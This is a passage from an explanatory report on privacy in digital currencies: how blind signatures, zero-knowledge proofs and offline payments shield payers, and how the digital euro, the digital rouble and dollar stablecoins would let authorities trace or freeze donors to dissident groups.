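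Project Hamilton, a ledger of this kind by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, handled more than a million payments a second. It doesn't store names but does show which digital banknotes turned into which others. *Beware the Weak Sentinel* (2024) added hidden amounts and a way to audit the total money supply, using commitments like Anna's. Each part of the ledger then ran at 30% of its original speed, but eight parts together still handled about 135,000 payments a second. A tracer could still follow the money from one banknote to the next, but without knowing the amounts.

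### Payments between two devices

Offline payments are the exception because the bank isn't involved. Two people hold their phones or cards together, and tamper-resistant chips in the devices lower the payer's balance and raise the recipient's. Tang and Si compare this to cash. The European Central Bank plans an offline digital euro alongside an online one with accounts at payment companies. Grothoff and colleagues write that the online design would make it possible to link payments to individuals, while the offline version is meant to offer anonymity up to a limit.

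The privacy depends on the chip. No one checks payments against a list of spent coins, so anyone who breaks into a chip could copy the money inside and spend it more than once. Chaum and colleagues expect successful attacks on any affordable device once enough money is at stake, and Grothoff and colleagues predict that the offline digital euro will not be secure. Both groups promote a rival design that needs no special chip, but they can cite many chips that attackers have broken.

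PayOff tries to limit the damage by having phones prove that offline payments are valid, as in its online design, and by letting the central bank detect money spent twice when the phones reconnect. However, catching a cheat may expose some honest people's payments, according to Senn and colleagues. *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (2025) also recommends combining zero-knowledge proofs with blind signatures, so that even the data a device sends later reveals little.

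Because the two devices must be close together, offline payments, like cash, are of little use for sending money to an organisation in exile.

### The four tests compared

| Design | List a group's donors | Profile a person's spending | Freeze a payer | Freeze a payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank account or payment app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code names on a central ledger | Yes, after asking for the names | Yes, after asking for the name | Yes | Yes |
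| Coins with blind signatures | No | No, only withdrawals | In part: coins on the phone work until they expire | Yes |
| Private accounts with zero-knowledge proofs | Only if enough institutions cooperate | Only if enough institutions cooperate | Yes, if the rules include a blacklist or enough institutions cooperate | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Offline payments between devices | No | No, only top-ups | In part: money on the device still works | Only when the payee deposits the money |

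The table assumes that the technology works as designed and that the police use only payment data. They often have more.

### Matching times and amounts

Blind signatures remove the link between a withdrawal and a payment, but both still have a time and an amount. If a customer withdraws €137 and a banned fund receives €137 two minutes later, the police could link the two without breaking the cryptography. BIS gives the example of a supermarket and a bank that compare records to try to identify a shopper. The bank looks for customers who live near the supermarket and have withdrawn at least as much as the shopper spent.

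A single payment could usually have come from many customers, but repeated payments narrow down who made them. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and 50,000 of them withdraw coins each day. A fund receives exactly €37 on six different days, which suggests one regular donor. If that donor always withdrew coins on the day of the gift, they will appear in the bank's withdrawal records for all six days. The chance that a customer who withdrew at random would appear in all six is 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million.

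Real customers don't withdraw coins at random, and anyone who withdraws them every morning would be on the lists too. The donor can also defeat the method by withdrawing €200 on payday and spending it over the month. Fixed coin values help a little, because a withdrawal of €8 looks the same for everyone.

If a country adopted payer anonymity, AI could matter most in this kind of matching. Searching for payments to a recipient would no longer give the police the payers' names, only weak statistical clues spread over millions of withdrawals. A model could combine those clues with location data and rank the likely donors. Because donors would be rare, it would also flag many people who had not donated.

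### Few people to hide among

A payment is more anonymous when many others are made the same way. BIS notes that the protection from eCash 2.0's mix network is proportional to the number of coins in a batch. A coin in a batch of three could be confused with only two others, so it is easier to trace than one in a batch of 10,000.

A similar problem arises if few people use private money. In both Tourbillon and Taler, banks identify customers who withdraw coins, so the state can get a list of them. That list is useless to the police if most of the population buys groceries with the coins, but if only 2,000 people in a city use them, and many of those are activists, it is almost as useful as a list of an activist's contacts. Police in Xinjiang treated going "off grid" as suspicious, and they could treat withdrawing private money the same way.

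The identity check also gives the government a simple way to deny people the coins. It can order banks to refuse withdrawals to known activists, who would then have only traceable money. It could also set the withdrawal limit so low that the coins would cover small purchases, such as coffee, but not larger ones, such as hiring a bus.

### The phone itself

A payment travels over a network, which can reveal which phone sent it. In Tourbillon, the customer's app sends the coins straight to the shop's bank, which could record the phone's internet address. Russian investigators had the internet address of Andrei Khoroshko, the man on trial for small tips to a blogger. Senn and colleagues record which designs need an anonymous communication network, one that relays messages to hide where they came from. PayOff assumes that customers have one. That assumption is weakest in countries like Russia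 and China, where it matters most and where the government blocks Tor, the best-known network of this kind.

Even when a payment is private, other parts of the purchase often identify the buyer. The BIS warns that its prototypes can't stop shops from identifying people through reward cards or facial recognition. Taler buyers use their coins to sign a contract for each purchase, and the authorities can ask the shop for it. The contract for a book sent by post will probably include a delivery address.

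A phone can also contain its owner's whole payment history. Soldiers in Myanmar stop people at checkpoints and scroll through their payment apps. They would learn just as much from a wallet app for private coins, unless it deleted its records.

The app is the weakest point if the government supplies it. In the worked example, the customer's privacy depended on the blinding number 2, which only her phone had. If the app secretly sent the 2 to the central bank, the bank could calculate 5 × 2³ when the coin came back, get 7 again, and look up who had withdrawn it, without the customer noticing. Taler's code is public, so experts can look for such a trick, but users would also need to know that the app on their phones was built from that code.

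## Whether governments would adopt and keep these protections

A government that supplies the payment app can undo the privacy built into it, so the protection cryptography offers depends on what governments choose to build and whether their successors keep it. In *Central Bank Digital Currencies*, Jeff Nijsse and Andrea Pinto compared 20 projects and found that central banks research strong privacy but drop most of it before launch. Seven of the currencies had launched, in China, the Bahamas, Nigeria, Jamaica, Iran, Russia and Kazakhstan. None of them has a documented way to hide payers from the authorities. Kazakhstan's currency is advertised as anonymous on request, but no public document explains how this works.

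### The digital euro

The digital euro is the most advanced project in a large democratic economy, but the law behind it is still a draft. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 19 December 2025, according to the Bundesbank's *The digital euro* (2026). In July 2026 the European Parliament voted 416 to 169 to open talks with the Council, according to its *Digital euro* (2026).

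Fernando Navarrete, who leads the European Parliament's work on the digital euro, had proposed starting with an offline version and adding an online one only if private companies had built no alternative by 2029. He argued that offline money would protect users' data about as well as cash. Crypto Valley Journal's *EU Council clears the way for digital euro* reports that the ECB and the Council both insisted on an online version too.

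On 19 November 2026 negotiators ended talks on the digital euro without a deal after more than 14 hours. According to the Italian site Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026), they could not agree whether people under foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognise should have access to the currency. They had in mind the judges at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. One of them, Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that the sanctions had cut off bank cards and accounts with American companies. The EU is thus already arguing about account freezes, although the government it worries about is foreign.

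The ECB aims to be ready to issue the digital euro in 2029 if the law passes in 2026. It plans a pilot for the second half of 2027 with its own staff, employees of 19 national central banks and 36 payment companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026).

Under the draft, a customer's bank would see online payments much as it sees card payments now. The central banks would settle them under code names and could not connect a payment to a person. Offline payments get more protection, because Article 37 of the Commission's proposal forbids banks and central banks from keeping any record of them. A bank would store only top-ups and withdrawals, with the amount, time, account and a device identifier. The Council of the EU would let banks use that identifier only to provide the offline service and to meet their money-laundering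 duties. Police could therefore get a list of people who use offline money, but could not see what they bought.

The European Parliament (2026) wants stronger protections. Recital 54a of its negotiating text calls for settlement to rely on techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which would make payments unlinkable. A recital guides courts in interpreting a law but does not by itself bind the ECB.

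The Euronews article *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reports that an ECB official dismissed privacy fears at a Lisbon conference in November. That is fair as far as the central bank's own access goes. But machine learning can still be used on payments recorded under code names, and in October 2025 the ECB chose Feedzai, a Portuguese company, to supply software that scores digital euro payments for fraud risk.

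### The digital rouble

The Bank of Russia runs the platform that holds every digital rouble wallet, and customers reach it through their ordinary banking apps. Tang and Si point out that a central ledger gives its operator access to all the records by default, and Nijsse and Pinto classify the digital rouble as having no anonymity. The only protection its promoters advertise is encryption, which can keep hackers out but is certified by the FSB, the security service that prosecutes Navalny's donors.

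A July 2025 law required Russia's largest banks to offer the digital rouble from 1 September 2026, and shops with yearly sales above 120 million roubles (about $1.6 million) to accept it. Other banks and smaller shops follow in 2027 and 2028, and the smallest shops are exempt. Individuals can keep using ordinary roubles.

The currency would mostly add convenience for investigators who already know the recipient. They could run one search at one institution, rather than ask every bank for its records as they did with the foundation's donors. It would help more with a classifier, which works better when it can use payments from all the banks, as Project Hertha found.

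### The United States and stablecoins

An executive order of January 2025 forbids US federal agencies to issue or promote a central bank digital currency for the public, partly to protect individual privacy. The Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 17 July 2025 by 219 votes to 210, was written to put the ban into statute so that a later president could not lift it alone. The bill exempts a dollar currency that is open, can be used without permission and is as private as cash, but few existing designs would meet those conditions.

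Rejecting a CBDC does not remove existing bank and card records. Bank of America needed only such records to list customers who had been in Washington around 6 January 2021.

On the same day in July 2025, the House passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (privately issued tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar). The president signed it the next day, and it takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. An issuer must be able to freeze, seize or destroy its tokens, and must do so when lawfully ordered to. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal.

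A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain, which is usually a public ledger. The program records how many tokens each address holds. To freeze an address, the issuer adds it to a blocklist, and the program then rejects any transfer of those tokens. The owner still has the private key but can't use it to move them.

Stablecoins also expose donors in a way that bank accounts do not. If a protest group publishes its wallet address, anyone can see which addresses have paid it. That includes foreign police whose requests no American bank would answer. To identify the donors, the police would then need customer records from a cryptocurrency exchange.

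| Money | Who can see a payment | Who can freeze the money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital euro, online | The customer's bank, and central banks under code names | The customer's bank, on a legal order | Draft law, with a pilot planned for 2027 |
| Digital euro, offline | Payer and payee | Nobody while it stays on the device | As above |
| Digital rouble | The Bank of Russia, and probably the customer's bank | The Bank of Russia | Legal duty on the largest banks since September 2026 |
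| Dollar stablecoins | Anyone, under addresses instead of names | The issuer | US law takes effect by January 2027 |

### How privacy gets lost before launch

Brazil's central bank tested several privacy tools on Drex, its planned digital currency, and published the problems it found. One tool, Anonymous Zether, hid the parties to a payment but could not guarantee that regulators would get the information they were entitled to. Another, Rayls, cut the system's speed from 150 payments a second to fewer than 10. The central bank then moved on to other features.

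Nijsse and Pinto identify four causes in this and similar cases. The first two, money-laundering rules and slow software, are the ones Brazil met. The third is liability, because regulators cannot hold any institution responsible for monitoring payments that none can read. The fourth is incentives, because officials and banks directly face fines and sanctions after a laundering scandal, while the harm from weak privacy is spread across millions of people who have no part in the decision.

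Faster software would remove only one of these causes. The others apply in democracies too, and the Bank of England has decided that a digital pound would be private but not anonymous.

### Would the protections reach the people who need them?

An obvious objection to privacy-preserving money is that the governments most likely to misuse payment data are the least likely to give it up, and the record supports this. China kept the ability to trace payments, Russia offers no anonymity, and Iran has not specified any. Even governments with little interest in tracking down donors, such as Brazil's and Britain's, have rejected anonymity. If a government did adopt it, a later one could remove it by changing the law or updating the app.

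One reply is that the protections are meant for countries that are still democratic. Leaders who erode democracy usually do it gradually, and many lose an election before they finish, as Corrales and Stokes found. Suppose a leader has four years until the next election and needs two years to amend the law, rewrite the software and move people to a new app. The opposition's donors would stay hidden for half the term, which might be long enough to affect the election.

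How long a protection lasts depends on who can change it. A government with a parliamentary majority can amend an ordinary law in weeks. No single EU member state could rewrite the digital euro regulation, so its rules would probably survive if one country became authoritarian. But that country's police could still order local banks to hand over records of the online payments they see.

A government also cannot seize data that nobody collected, so a later ban could not be used, as one was in Belarus, against people who gave to a group while it was legal. This is the best of the replies, but the protection covers only past payments, because a new government can start recording on its first day.

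A third argument is that open code and shared keys make tampering visible. Few central banks have tested this. Of the 20 projects that Nijsse and Pinto studied, only Drex and Project Hamilton have public source code. Even with public code, outsiders could not check the privacy of the online digital euro, because it depends partly on the ECB's computers keeping pseudonyms separate from identities. Shared keys are somewhat more effective, because each institution that holds part of a key knows when someone asks to use it. Several institutions would therefore know about a mass unmasking of users, and any of them might leak it.

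Seeing a change is most useful where people can act on it. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, people who discovered a change could stop it. In a country without them, users would at least learn that they should switch to cash.

### The records that would remain

All three replies concern the new money, which would exist alongside bank transfers, cards and payment apps. If 300 of a banned group's 1,000 donors had used private coins, the police would still get the other 700 names from the banks.

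Regular donors would have to use private money every time to avoid leaving a record. Suppose someone gives monthly and uses private money for nine gifts in ten, paying by card when their phone is dead or they have run out of coins. If the lapses are random, the chance that all 12 of a year's gifts are private is 0.9¹², or 28%. Nearly three in four such donors would leave at least one record with their name on it, and one record was enough to convict people in Russia.

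A private currency would therefore protect donors well only if the organisation accepted no other form of payment. An organisation could adopt that rule while the rest of the country still used cards, but it would lose donors who find the currency inconvenient.

### What criminals would gain

Anonymity would also protect criminals. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals launder about 2.7% of the world's output each year, and that the authorities seize well under 1% of that money. Investigators also use payment records to convict people whose money they never recover. The seizure rate leaves out these convictions and the crimes that surveillance deters, so it does not prove critics' claim that financial surveillance achieves little.

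Secrecy also does not always benefit dissidents. Navalny's foundation became known for exposing the hidden wealth of Russian officials, and a payment system that concealed everyone's money would help those officials hide theirs.

Both criminals and people with legitimate reasons for privacy used Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said he had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing the recipients. Circle, which issues a large stablecoin, froze the tokens held at the sanctioned addresses. A US appeals court later ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

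Payer anonymity helps criminals much less than a cryptocurrency mixer does, because the payee stays visible. A blackmailer or a bribed official would still have to explain the income. But the person who pays the bribe stays hidden, and so does someone who sends money to terrorists. Criminals could also recruit other people to receive money for them, as they already do with bank accounts.

Payment limits make large sums hard to move. With the $10,000 monthly allowance that the Atlantic Council suggests, moving $10 million in a month would take 1,000 people with verified identities. But limits do little about terrorism, which is often cheap. In a 2015 study of 40 jihadist cells in Europe, Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that three-quarters of their plots had cost less than $10,000. Many of the cells relied on salaries and savings, which look ordinary in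 bank records, so the present system would also miss much of this money.

The harder choice is between allowing private payments up to a limit and giving an authority a key that can unmask any user. Nijsse and Pinto rate designs by how well they fit money-laundering rules. Designs that let a designated authority unmask a user score high, blind signatures score in the middle, and methods that irreversibly hide a payer among other users score low. So the features that make a design acceptable to regulators are often the ones an authoritarian successor would want. A zero-knowledge proof that a payment is below a limit avoids this problem because nobody holds a key to misuse. The drawback is that police could not trace a small payment even with good reason. The EU's data-protection authorities accepted roughly this drawback in 2023, when they recommended exempting small online payments in digital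 euros from tracing for anti-money-laundering purposes.

### Cash, warrants, deletion and notice

The oldest safeguard that needs no cryptography is keeping cash usable. One of the three laws in the Council of the EU's *Single Currency Package* (2025) concerns the legal status of notes and coins, and the Council's version would bar most shops from refusing them. The exceptions are distance selling and unstaffed tills, according to Mondaq's *Council of the EU agrees position on the digital euro*. A separate EU law bans cash payments above €10,000 to businesses from July 2027.

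Even governments with authoritarian tendencies sometimes protect cash. Hungary's parliament added a right to pay in cash to the constitution in April 2025, while Viktor Orbán was in power. A month earlier, the same majority had banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended.

If each warrant had to name a person or account, a judge could still approve a search of one suspect's account, but not a search of everybody's accounts by a program looking for suspects. Finding suspects this way is the one thing that AI adds, and warrants are the least burdensome protection against it. However, they work only if judges are willing to refuse them and the government keeps the requirement. Russian courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a hundred, and the Canadian government suspended the need for a court order during its emergency, although two courts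 later ruled against the government.

Deleting payment records early would have helped many of Navalny's donors, because most of the cases reached court more than two years after the donations. If banks had deleted the records after two years, most of the evidence would have been gone before prosecutions picked up, unless investigators had already copied it. But FATF's standards require banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, so a country that wanted a shorter period would have to break with rules that most of the world follows.

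The last safeguard is telling people that somebody has looked at their account. Since 1978 a US law has required federal agencies, with many exceptions, to notify a customer before they get records from a bank. The biggest exception is the suspicious-transaction report, which a bank may not mention to the customer because a launderer who knew about it could move the money. Telling the customer some months later would address most of that concern and let wrongly suspected people complain. Notice could help even where the courts do not, since a donor who learns in time that the security service has asked for their records can leave the country. A government that wants to catch donors would therefore be unlikely to allow it.
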